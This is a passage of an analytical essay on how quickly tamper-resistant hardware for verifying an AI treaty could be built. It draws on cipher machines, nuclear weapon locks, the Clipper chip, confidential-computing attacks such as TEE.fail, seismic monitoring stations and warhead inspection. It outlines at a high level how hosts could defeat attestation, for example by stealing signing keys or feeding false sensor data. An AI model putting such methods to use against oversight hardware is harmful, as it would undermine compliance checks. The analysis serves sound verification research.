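Opponents read seven of these ten systems to some degree. The ten are not a random sample, and several were old or meant for less important messages, so 70 percent is not an estimate of the general failure rate. Still, failure was common even among systems that great powers trusted with important secrets. The Allies used the compromised convoy code through 1943, according to HistoryNet.

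Some machines may also have survived because nobody attacked them very hard. Typex, the main British machine, resembled Enigma, and Hüttenhain explained that the Germans made no great effort against it because they wrongly believed Enigma couldn't be broken. Even against SIGABA, the recorded German effort lasted only about six months, while the work on Enigma lasted more than a decade. NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) calls SIGABA the only machine system of the war that stayed completely unbroken, but according to Mucklow, the Germans made no headway against Typex either.

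For the owner of a working device, the absence of bad news is weak evidence. Let *b* be the chance that an opponent has broken it, and *d* the chance that the owner would have noticed by now if so. If the owner has noticed nothing, the chance that the device is broken is

b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)].

Suppose the owner of a cipher machine starts out believing there is a 50 percent chance that codebreakers have broken it. A year with no sign of a break lowers that chance to 9 percent if the owner would notice nine breaks in ten, but only to 47 percent if the owner would notice one in ten.

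The Americans know as much as they do about how well SIGABA resisted attack because they won the war. They captured truckloads of German cipher equipment, read German reports and questioned German codebreakers. An inspector under a treaty would not expect that kind of access to the host country, so it would have to judge its device with about as much information as the German navy had about Enigma.

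### What transfers to a treaty device

The mathematics transfers very well. A verification device could use standard encryption and digital signature methods that cryptographers have attacked in public for decades. These methods follow Kerckhoffs's principle, so both governments can study them in full. They lack the proof of security that SIGSALY's key had and rely instead on problems that mathematicians believe are hard to solve, but they are much more practical. Because a crash program wouldn't need to invent them, it could reasonably expect to quickly secure messages sent from a data center to the inspector's capital.

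Protecting the key is a different problem. SIGSALY had friendly operators at both ends and the enemy somewhere in between, whereas a verification device has the enemy at one end, along with the key that signs the reports. Kerckhoffs's principle makes this worse in one respect, because it deliberately makes all of the security depend on the key. The wartime equivalent would be to leave a SIGABA in Berlin with only a locked drawer protecting the current month's key list.

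The STU-III comes closest to this situation. NSA planned to distribute so many phones that it assumed adversaries would take some apart, so it put a special coating on the chips. Nicholas Piazzola, who headed the project's task force, told Burnham that losing the hardware to another country would not damage the system's security. The coating suggests that a fast program can include some physical protection. But the *Cryptolog* article reports only that NSA's engineers were confident in the coating two years before the phones were due, which is not evidence that it worked.

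NSA also split each phone's key in two so that security didn't depend on the coating alone. One part was in a small plug that the user could remove and take home, so a thief who stole the phone overnight would not have the whole key. A verification device can't use this method in the same way. It has to sign reports day and night in a building where the inspector is usually absent, so any plug it needs to work has to stay there with the host.

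A host might be able to cheat without the key. SIGSALY's designers never had to worry that the speech going in was false, because a user like Churchill had no reason to play a recording of someone else into his telephone. The host of a verification device, however, might disconnect the sensor from the real chips and connect it to a few chips doing only permitted work. The device would then sign the false readings with a genuine key, and the signature would be valid.

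## Chips and locks that must resist the person holding them

The designers of SIGSALY and SIGABA could rely on loyal operators. Other engineers have had to protect devices from the people holding them. An early example was the American nuclear weapons stationed among allies.

### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, and allied crews operated some of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. The National Security Archive describes the locks' aim as preventing "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

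On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for all the weapons assigned to NATO commands. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who called the work a crash program. Wiesner thought it could begin almost at once because development-quality hardware already existed. The fastest of his five options would be complete in June 1963, but it covered only Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft on highest alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which was expected to cost about $23 million and take 26 months, until August 1964. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project priority over other government work.

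The first locks took even less time. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, reports that kits for missiles reached the Air Force about seven months after the money became available. Such a short time for a device meant to resist the people around it seems to count against the argument.

Wiesner's memorandum helps explain the speed. He listed four problems, from easiest to hardest: stopping one deranged person, meeting the legal and political requirement that the United States keep control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or a battle, and guarding against seizure by an organized group or a foreign power. Wiesner expected the available locks to stop a deranged individual and deter the troops. But he wrote that they could not fully protect a seized weapon until engineers developed a way for it to destroy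 itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

A foreign power studying a captured weapon in its laboratory is in much the same position as the host of a verification device. The crash program was fast partly because it put off defending against such an opponent.

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the locks, had trouble defining the harder job. Stevens writes that they had no performance specification because nobody had settled what the threats were or how a weapon should respond to them. Sandia created a division to play the attacker and hired two outside contractors, who worked from July 1963 to November 1965. Sandia then disbanded the team and shelved the technology until a customer wanted it.

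An earlier test had shown that a lock can withstand expert attack and still be breakable. NSA specialists spent about two weeks trying to discover the code of a prototype PAL and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same division as the lock's inventor, was not satisfied and found a way to discover the code. Stevens suggests that a red team's knowledge of the technology may matter more than its independence from the designers. A treaty red team would therefore need the designers' help, which is awkward if some of them work for the other government.

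Coded PALs went through at least four generations, Categories A, B, D and F, and some lists add a Category C. The earliest used a four-digit code and the latest a twelve-digit one. Categories D and F permanently disabled the weapon if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to bypass the lock. The Livermore laboratory started work on that protection in 1961 and demonstrated it by 1964, but installing it took far longer. In 1962 Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks as an interim measure for weapons that could not easily be fitted with coded PALs. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

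By 1987 specialists believed that even a thief with one of the newest weapons, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. They may well have been right, but no foreign government is publicly known to have had one to test, so this confidence rests on the Americans' own tests.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephone users strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to listen to their calls. This put the government in roughly the position of an inspector, because the users would have the chip and some of them would have good reason to defeat it.

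Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that NSA drew up the key escrow plan hurriedly after learning that AT&T was about to sell a telephone encryption device. The chip was tamper-resistant and used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Each call carried a packet containing its key, in a form that only the government could read. Two agencies each held half of what was needed to read it, so neither could listen alone. To stop users from leaving the packet out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid one.

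Many people asked why they should trust Skipjack, a secret cipher, so the government let five outside experts examine it. Their interim report, in July 1993, found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack through a shortcut. The experts recognized that a caller's security depended on the whole system, but they left everything except the cipher for a later report.

Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T, examined how the chip enforced the government's access, which the interim report had not covered. NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. In April 1994, a year after the announcement, he wrote a paper showing that users could make the government's packet useless while keeping the full strength of Skipjack and still communicating with unmodified chips. The check on the packet had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values,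 which Blaze calls "a very low barrier even in 1993".

The other chip accepted the altered packet as valid. Officials would have discovered the problem only when they tried to decrypt a suspect's call.

NIST, the government's standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that nothing else available did the same job (NIST 1994). This defense is fair if most criminals would use whatever telephone they bought, but it doesn't hold for someone willing to go to some trouble, as a state hiding a training run would be.

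Clipper's physical protection seems to have worked. Blaze didn't need to open the chip or learn how its Skipjack cipher worked, and the cipher stayed secret until NSA published it in 1998. But the chip still failed at the job the government had built it to do, so a red team for verification hardware would have to test whether the hardware's reports are true, as well as whether its casing resists tampering.

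### Ten years of confidential computing

Confidential computing is the closest commercial technology to AI verification hardware. It includes attestation, in which a chip signs a report of what it is running. Researchers have published attacks on these features for most of the time since Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015.

SGX protects part of a program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer can rent on a shared server. Nvidia's H100 extended this protection to AI chips, but it relies on a protected virtual machine running on the server's main processor, or CPU. In the table below, microcode means low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update.

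| Product | Released | Early serious break | What the attacker needed | Response | New silicon needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 2015 | Foreshadow, 2018 | Software running on the machine | Microcode and software updates | No, though later chips had a built-in fix |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2021 | CacheWarp, 2023 | Control of the server's software | Microcode update | No |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | Heckler and TDXdown, 2024 | Control of the server's software | Software updates | No |
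| Nvidia H100 confidential computing | 2023 | TEE.fail, 2025 | The server itself, control of its operating system and about $1,000 of equipment | Intel and AMD issued advisories but planned no fix | Yes, in the CPU |

Researchers published a serious break of each product within about three years of its release. Foreshadow exposed the keys that SGX used to sign its attestations. Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, describes CacheWarp as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. *Proof of Cloud*, a 2025 paper about where protected programs run, cites two more attacks from that year, Heracles on AMD's system and TDXploit on Intel's. Each break was possible by the time it was published, and possibly sooner. The researchers had modest budgets, and a government could have found the same flaws earlier and kept them secret.

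The vendors dealt with three of the four breaks in the table without replacing any chips, which would help a rushed program. But the update system can have flaws of its own. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed that a weakness in the way AMD's chips checked microcode would let someone load a malicious version.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that require physical access to a server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4, and that TEE.fail followed within weeks and worked on the current type, DDR5. The equipment was cheap, costing less than $50 for Battering RAM.

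TEE.fail produced almost exactly the failure an inspector would fear. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines, some of them fully updated and still officially trusted. They then used the keys to run AI work on Nvidia hardware with none of the protection switched on, while the system's reports showed that everything was in order. They did not have to break the Nvidia chip itself because, as SecurityWeek explains, Nvidia's system treats the CPU's protected virtual machine as its anchor of trust.

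Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed to attack a secure enclave at three minutes, for someone who holds the hardware and also controls the operating system. A host would already control the operating system. Suppose its data center has 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server. Even if the host had to repeat the attack on all 12,500 servers, the work would take 625 hours at three minutes each, or about eight working days for ten technicians. The real job would probably take longer, but the host could choose when to do it and reuse the equipment.

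SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. Both companies exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. This is reasonable for their usual customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and other customers, and the cloud company has guards, locked doors and a reputation to lose. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically.

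Under a treaty, the guards would work for the party with a reason to attack. Some proposed remedies have the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* would have an organization vouch for the machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would add evidence of which data center a protected program is running in. That evidence would reassure a bank whose program ran in a cloud company's well-guarded building, but an American inspector would learn little from it if the building belonged to the Chinese government.

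The two governments would also have to trust the chip's maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists what users of that system must assume, including that AMD put no backdoors in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe and has written firmware without exploitable flaws. It also notes that an attestation proves which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is correct.

### How much the breaks prove

TEE.fail is weak evidence that nobody can protect a server from its owner, because Intel and AMD had not tried to stop this kind of attack.

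The server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which *TEE Anchor* identifies as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The older consumer version of SGX varied the encryption with every write to memory and resisted this class of attack. Intel dropped that protection from its server chips, which needed to cover far more memory. A government paying for verification hardware could ask for it back and accept the loss of speed or capacity, since a crash program tolerates such losses. It would still have to wait for new CPUs, because the encryption circuit is part of the silicon.

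*AMD SEV-SNP* adds that AMD has begun to narrow the range of physical attacks it leaves out. In the meantime, the inspector could seal the server case. TEE.fail requires extra hardware inside the server, so a good seal might show signs of the intrusion even if it couldn't prevent it. This is the tamper-evident standard that Ansari recommends for treaties. The inspector would have to find the broken seal before relying on any more reports, because the host could remove the hardware and keep the stolen key.

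*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone, an attack that a seal would not have stopped. The chip derives the keys that sign its attestations from this secret. As the title suggests, someone who has the secret could make an insecure machine appear fully up to date. Milan went on sale in 2021, so about five years passed before anyone published this attack. During that time, AMD sold the chips to customers who wanted protection from this kind of opponent, one who controls the software but leaves the case closed.

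The 2026 break is therefore better evidence for the argument than TEE.fail. It defeated a protection that a large, experienced company had seriously tried to provide, on a product researchers had been attacking for years. An update might close the route to the secret, but a host that had already copied the secret would still have it. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system built on chips' own security features may require replacing insecure AI chips, and a stolen root secret is one thing that could make replacement necessary.

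### Sealed devices that held

Some devices have done much better. IBM's 4758, a security module that banks used to protect the keys behind customers' PINs, went on sale in 1997. A year later it became the first module certified at the top level of the US government's standard for such equipment.

IBM's engineers wrapped the module's circuits in a mesh of fine conductors and set them in resin. Sensors could detect drilling, radiation and unusual temperatures or voltages, and a battery kept them working when the module had no other power. If the sensors detected an attack, the module erased its keys. Nobody appears to have published a successful attack on the enclosure. IBM researchers had been working on this kind of protection since the late 1980s, so it took about ten years to get from early research to a certified product.

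Yet in 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, showed that a dishonest bank employee with the right permissions could extract valuable keys through the module's ordinary commands, without touching the casing. IBM fixed the flaw with new software. Certifiers had tested the enclosure against people trying to break in, but the weakness, as with Clipper, was in what the device would do for an authorized user.

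A verification enclosure would be harder to build in at least one respect, because it would need openings for cooling and cables. The 4758 was an expansion card that gave off little heat, so IBM could seal it in resin. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat that must escape through the enclosure, and it needs very fast connections to neighboring chips. Each opening is another place where the host could try to break in. Designers could avoid much of this problem by sealing only a small processor that checks the AI chip's traffic, but they would then have to stop the host from routing traffic around it.

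False alarms would also matter more under a treaty. If a bank's module erases its keys because a delivery truck got too cold, the bank loads new ones. But a host whose device did the same would have to persuade the inspector that the cause was cold rather than tampering.

Game console owners are in a position closer to the host's, because millions of them have the hardware at home and some want to run pirated games. Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and for more than ten years nobody published a way past its hardware protection. The designers assumed the owner was the attacker, so they encrypted the console's memory and kept its most important keys where software could not read them.

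The Xbox One was also Microsoft's third console, and hackers had defeated the protection on both of its predecessors. The Xbox One's protection resisted them, but it came twelve years after the first Xbox, and by then Microsoft had seen how a very large number of motivated people attacked its products. Its security target was modest compared with what a treaty would require. Microsoft needed an attack to cost more than the games it would unlock, which is hundreds of dollars for most owners. A government that wanted to hide the training of a forbidden model could spend millions on the attack and still consider it cheap.

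## Seismic stations and warhead inspection equipment on the host's territory

A treaty device has to resist tampering by its host, much as a game console has to resist tampering by its owner, but the host also has to be convinced that the device isn't spying. Engineers faced both problems when they designed seismic stations to detect nuclear tests from inside another country and equipment to inspect warheads. These systems are the closest precedent for AI verification hardware, because the host would have had them on its own territory and would have had a strong reason to falsify the readings.

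In March 1989 Irwin Welber, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that Sandia had fielded the National Seismic Station, an unattended observatory for monitoring tests inside another country, "in less than 18 months". A year earlier Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, had written in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) that a complete solution to the problem of trustworthy treaty data had come "after nearly two decades of development". Both were probably right, because Welber was timing the construction of a station and Simmons was timing the search for a way to make its data believable to governments that distrusted each other.

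### What Sandia built in 18 months

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1977. Detecting small or muffled underground tests would require stations inside the Soviet Union, and the Soviets were unlikely to accept a permanent American staff at each one. Sandia therefore designed a station that could run without staff.

The station's seismometers sat at the bottom of a borehole about 100 meters deep. Equipment at the surface sent their readings to a distant receiving station by satellite. The whole system used 150 watts, about a fifth of what one H100 chip can draw. Generators made the electricity from the heat of burning propane, and two 2,000-liter tanks lasted about a year.

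Sandia put the security circuits down the borehole as well, close to the seismometers. For each second of data, the circuits computed an authentication word from the readings and a secret key, and the station transmitted the word with the readings. An inspector with the same key could repeat the calculation. If the host had altered the readings on the way, the two words would not match. The station changed its key periodically and stored enough keys for several years. If anyone tried to raise the underground package, the package destroyed the keys, and a radiation shield made it harder to read them by probing from outside.

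Depth protected the package cheaply, since an attacker would have to lift it up a narrow pipe or dig down to it. Like IBM's sealed module, the package gave off little heat, so this method would not suit an AI chip, which gives off much more.

Sandia National Laboratories built the 1978 station in 18 months partly because it had already spent about fifteen years working on the parts. According to *Sandia's FACT Site*, the laboratory set up a test site for seismic monitoring equipment in the early 1960s and developed an earlier Unmanned Seismic Observatory that could already detect tampering. It credits advances in satellite communications with making the 1978 station possible. The Air Force also funded research on unattended stations, including a method of recognizing important signals that Eterno described in *Special Event Detection for an Unattended Seismic Observatory* (1974), four years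 before the new station was ready.

### Five stations in friendly countries

The first station was installed underground in Tennessee in October 1978. In 1981 and early 1982, Sandia installed four more in South Dakota, New York, Ontario and Canada's Northwest Territories. *Seismic experiments at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory using RSTN data* describes the network as the prototype for one that could operate in the Soviet Union under a test ban. But the test ban talks stalled in 1980, and all five stations stayed in North America. The last one shut down in July 1988.

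Weather was the main threat to the seismic stations. *Regional Seismic Test Network (RSTN) Operations Final Report* (Harrer, 1989) lists what went wrong at each site. A lightning storm in June 1984 put the Tennessee station out of service until the following April. The generators worked well except in extreme cold, around −50°F. Harrer considers the network very successful, and for research it probably was. Under a treaty, though, a ten-month gap in the data would have caused a serious dispute, because the inspector would have had to decide whether to believe the host's claim that lightning was the cause.

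Technicians also had to pull the Tennessee package out of its borehole more than once for repairs. On Soviet territory, raising the package would have destroyed the keys, so each repair would have required new keys and probably a visit from the inspector.

The alarms were hard to interpret even in a friendly country. Lightning set off three false alarms in Tennessee in August 1982. The following March the access alarm went off again, and whoever checked the site found the dome door locked but a pin pushed out of its hasp, with no sign that anyone had opened the electronics vault. Harrer also records new bullet holes in a neighboring building and a stolen section of fence that month. The alarm rang at the local sheriff's office, which had no reason to cover up a break-in, whereas in the Soviet Union the police who answered it would have worked for the host.

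Nobody appears to have published an account of a red team attacking the station. Sandia may have held such a test in secret, as it had with the locks on nuclear weapons. Its published work on treaty equipment is mostly about reliability, and a reliability test, like a vaccine trial, has a known end. In the late 1980s, for example, Sandia built a tamper-protected video system for the IAEA to watch nuclear material between inspections. Ten units went through tests that simulated two and a half years of use, the expected life of their recorders, without any loss of surveillance.

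Even authentic data would not always have shown whether the host was cheating, because a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake. One theory predicted that explosions would be easier to pick out at high frequencies, where earthquake signals should fade faster. But when Sandia compared an explosion with a nearby earthquake of similar size, both recorded at Nelson, Nevada, only the earthquake was stronger than the background noise above 20 hertz. The researchers had more examples like this and could not yet explain them. Authentic power readings from AI chips can be just as ambiguous.

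The Los Angeles Times article *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets* reported in October 1987 that American scientists had installed seismometers around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan and were putting a matching one about 50 miles from the Nevada test site. Because the hosts had agreed to this, it shows that willing governments can get equipment into place, but it is little evidence of whether the equipment would have survived an unwilling host.

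### Why authentic data took longer

The authentication word protected the inspector, but two other parties also had to accept the data. The cryptographer Don Coppersmith, reviewing a book Simmons edited, listed each side's worries and then asked, "Who supplies the hardware? Can that person cheat?" (quoted in WordDisk, *Gustavus Simmons*).

The inspector worries that the host might conceal a test by replacing the real signal with a forged, quiet one. Ross Anderson uses a toy example in *Nuclear Command and Control* to show how a secret key prevents this and how it can fail. Suppose a valid message is a three-digit number that leaves a secret remainder, say 12, when divided by 337. A forger who doesn't know the remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. But a forger who has seen one valid message, such as 012, can add 337 to get another, 349. A secure method makes the authentication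 word depend on the whole message in a way that old messages don't reveal. With a 32-bit word, a guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

If the station encrypted its transmissions, a host worried about spying could not tell whether it was sending earthquake readings or intelligence about a nearby air base. Sandia therefore sent the readings unencrypted, with the authentication word attached. Johnson (1989), in *Data Transmission Authentication Techniques for Use in Unattended Surveillance Systems*, gives the same reason for authenticating data from unattended cameras without encrypting them. The host could read the seismic data immediately, but the authentication word still looked like a random number to anyone without the key. According to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, the discovery that digital signatures could carry hidden information came from an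 American missile-counting scheme of 1978.

The inspector could hand over each key after it expired so that the host could check the old authentication words, but any hidden message would have left the country weeks or months earlier.

The recordings must also convince other governments. Suppose the United States accuses the Soviet Union of testing a bomb and shows the recording to the United Nations. With a shared secret key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so the Soviets could reply that the Americans had forged the recording. Digital signatures help because they use a private key to sign and a different, public key to check, so anyone can verify the recording. But Anderson points out that a state might still disown a message by claiming that a defector had leaked the private key. If the Americans built the signing unit, the Soviets could also say the Americans had kept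 a copy of the key.

Simmons's solution was to use several signing units, each from a different party, and connect them in a chain. With two parties, it works like this:

1. The seismometer produces a block of data, *d*.
2. The inspector's unit signs it, giving *s₁* = Sign(inspector's key, *d*).
3. The host's unit signs the data and the first signature together, giving *s₂* = Sign(host's key, *d* and *s₁*).
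4. The station transmits *d*, *s₁* and *s₂* unencrypted, and everyone rejects a record unless both signatures are valid.

The host and the inspector each supply a unit that signs the data with its own private key, so neither can forge the record alone to hide or invent a test. A third country that distrusts them both can add its own unit. A forger would then need all three private keys, so each government can trust the record if it trusts its own unit. No government has to keep any of the data secret from the others, and none can discredit the whole system by misbehaving alone.

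This answers the political problem elegantly, and a version of it would suit an AI treaty well. American and Chinese signing units could both approve the same report from a data center. But Simmons assumes that a trustworthy way to collect the data already exists, and he considers only later manipulation, such as forging, altering or resending the data. His solution doesn't cover a host that feeds false signals to the sensor.

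A two-party signature chain leaves the inspector's unit in the host's country. A host that copied the inspector's key could produce both signatures. Adding a third country's unit would help, but the host could attack that unit in the same laboratory.

### Comparing 18 months with two decades

The dates show how little of Simmons's problem the 18-month station had to solve.

| Date | What happened |
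|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Sandia sets up a site for testing seismic monitoring equipment |
| About 1970 | Sandia's work on trustworthy treaty data begins, counting back from Simmons's "nearly two decades" |
| October 1978 | The first station is running in Tennessee |
| 1981–82 | Four more stations complete the test network |
| 1988 | Simmons announces his solution, and the last of the five stations shuts down |
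| August 1993 | Sandia is still evaluating a successor |

About halfway through the two decades, Sandia fielded the station with an authentication word that would satisfy the inspector. The final method for satisfying hosts and third parties came ten years later, when the test network was closing. The laboratory also expected its next generation of stations to need new authentication hardware because they would produce data faster. Five years after Simmons announced his solution, Carr (1993) was still reporting on that next generation in *Evaluation of the Deployable Seismic Verification System at the Pinedale Seismic Research Facility*.

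The two decades are also a poor estimate for a new program. Researchers first published the idea of public-key cryptography, on which digital signatures depend, in 1976, several years after Simmons's group began its work. More money would not necessarily have produced that idea sooner. A program starting now would have digital signatures and Simmons's method of combining them from the start, but it would still need an enclosure for the inspector's key.

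### The test-ban network

Governments built a worldwide version of such a network only after 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015) reports that planners expected to spend three years preparing to verify the treaty. Nearly twenty years later, about 85 percent of the facilities were complete and certified.

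The network was useful long before it was complete. Its first stations began officially reporting in 2000, and it detected North Korea's nuclear tests in 2006, 2009 and 2013. After the 2013 test, governments received the first data within hours, and a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon weeks later. A treaty on AI chips might also be worth starting with only some of its equipment installed, although a host could move forbidden work to a data center that had none.

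Most of the delay probably had little to do with hostile states. The plans called for stations in Antarctica, on remote islands and under the ocean, and some countries were slow to cooperate. Protection against forgery came fairly quickly. In 1996 *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia report, recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. Two years later *Data surety demonstrations* described tests of authentication hardware, and by 1999, according to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, authentication had become a condition of certification. Engineers had shown that it worked at seismic and infrasound stations, which detect low-frequency sound, and were adapting it for stations that detect radioactive particles. About three years is reasonable for adding signatures to such varied equipment, and that pace counts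 against the argument that resisting an adversary is always the slow part.

But the physical security was modest. A presentation by Sandia National Laboratories (2014) describes equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports when someone opens it. Host countries own and staff the stations, so a hostile host would have plenty of time alone with the equipment. Few engineers would expect a lock and a switch to stop a state with that much access.

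The system can tolerate this because analysts in Vienna compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network and look for sudden changes in its background noise. They review roughly 100 to 300 events on a typical day, most of them earthquakes. If a host replaced its station's data with an old, quiet recording, the data would soon lack an earthquake that stations in neighboring countries had recorded. To avoid discovery, the host would have to remove its own explosion while leaving every natural event in place, and it could not alter the recordings abroad. AI chips could not be cross-checked this way, because there is no natural event that every untampered chip would record.

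The designers also began without agreeing on whom they were defending against. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, published in 1996, eight years after Simmons had announced a complete solution, lists a consensus on the likely threats, and on which parties to trust, among the issues still open. It also warns that the Vienna data center might be a single point of failure. Sandia's weapon-lock engineers had the same difficulty agreeing on an adversary in the 1960s. Governments in a crash program for AI verification could agree faster if they wanted to, but they would have to reveal something about their own methods of attack.

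### One device that two governments must approve

Warhead inspection is harder than seismic monitoring because the measurement itself can reveal secrets. In July 1989 American scientists held a radiation detector over a missile launcher on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and found clear signs of uranium and plutonium in the warhead, enough to prove that the weapon was there. But a detailed radiation spectrum can also reveal a weapon's design, which nuclear states guard closely.

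Warhead inspection equipment usually relies on an information barrier, a sealed box containing a detector and a computer that shows the inspector only a green or red light. The computer might check, for example, whether an object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Each answer reveals at most one bit of information. However, an inspector who could choose twenty yes-or-no questions might distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possible designs, so the two sides have to fix the questions in advance.

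The host must certify the warhead inspection equipment, which means confirming that it won't leak secrets or endanger the weapon. The inspector must authenticate it, which means confirming that it measures what it should and that nobody has altered it. Each side would like to be the last to examine the equipment alone, because whoever has it last could change it. After the equipment has measured a real warhead, the host won't let it leave, since its memory or components might contain secrets, so the inspector can't take it home to look for tampering.

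Random selection helps guard against tampering. Suppose engineers build ten identical boxes, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes apart the other nine. If the host has altered one box, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement. But if all ten contain the same hidden flaw, taking nine apart helps only if someone recognizes the flaw.

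The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA started in 1996, was the most serious attempt to use such equipment. IAEA inspectors were to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons had agreed properties without learning its classified shape or composition. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, Americans measured a real weapon component behind an information barrier while Russian specialists watched. The three parties ended the initiative in 2002 and declared the technical task complete, but neither country placed weapon material under inspection through it. In 2009, thirteen years after the initiative began, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov demonstrated a measuring system developed for such inspections.

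Britain and Norway took a slower and more open approach, starting in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway learn how to make a weapon, so the researchers used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played an inspector without nuclear weapons. Engineers from both countries also built an information barrier from simple electronics that both sides could examine. Their work showed that two governments can design such a barrier jointly, but not that it would withstand a state determined to cheat, since the two countries were friends and were not protecting a real weapon.

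### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

A test of a property such as plutonium mass is easy to fool, because a lump of plutonium might pass as a warhead. Comparing the object with a genuine warhead is a stricter test, but it seems to require a record of the genuine one. In 2014, researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory proposed a way around this using zero-knowledge proofs, in which one side shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

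The researchers send neutrons through the object and count how many reach each of many detectors. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. Suppose that total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead adds 3,000 counts at one detector. The host preloads that detector with about 2,000. If the object is genuine, the inspector sees about 5,000 at every detector, which reveals nothing about the pattern inside.

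Random variation doesn't reveal the secret either. These counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose spread depends only on its average. If the host also draws the preload at random from a Poisson distribution, the total has an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71, whether the warhead contributed 3,000 counts or 1,000. A fake that let through 3,400 neutrons instead of 3,000 would bring the total to about 5,400, more than five standard deviations too high.

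A dishonest host might try to load the detectors to match a fake. To counter this, the inspector can randomly choose which set of preloaded detectors to use on the known genuine warhead and which to use on the object under test. If the host has prepared the sets differently, it has about an even chance of escaping notice each time. After ten repetitions with newly prepared detectors, its chance of escaping notice every time is about 1 in 1,000.

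Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, saw a practical weakness in this method. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) explains that because the preloaded counts are secret, the host would have to control the detectors and carry out the measurement. The inspector would then have little reason to trust the equipment. The mathematics protects the host's secret but does not solve the certification and authentication problem.

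Marleau's alternative, CONFIDANTE, places two objects on opposite sides of one detector. A cylinder with a pattern of holes rotates around the detector, and the pattern on one half is the inverse of the pattern on the other. When the cylinder blocks radiation from part of one object, it lets radiation through from the same part of the other. If the objects are identical, the total radiation reaching the detector stays constant apart from random noise. The detector never holds a secret template, so the inspector could in principle operate it and watch the data live.

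The Sandia team tested the device at the Livermore laboratory with two plutonium dioxide hemispheres it already knew were identical. The count stayed constant for the hemispheres but varied when the team tried two different objects. This was a fair test of the physics, but nobody was trying to deceive the device, and the team had not yet tried it on a warhead. A slight misalignment could also expose the outline of a weapon. Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number that nobody could work backwards from, but the host would have to certify the electronics that did this. The method also needs one warhead that both sides accept as genuine before it can confirm any others.

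Inspectors would use equipment like this for short periods, with both sides present. A data center needs something closer to a device that guards items between visits. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia monitor for containers and other items. The monitor signs its data at the source, numbers each message so that nobody can resend an old one unnoticed, and destroys its private key when it detects tampering. Sandia had put essentially the same system, with weaker cryptography, down a borehole in Tennessee four decades earlier.

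### Was the problem money?

These programs may have been slow because few governments wanted them to be fast. If so, their long delays are poor evidence of how quickly a crash program could work.

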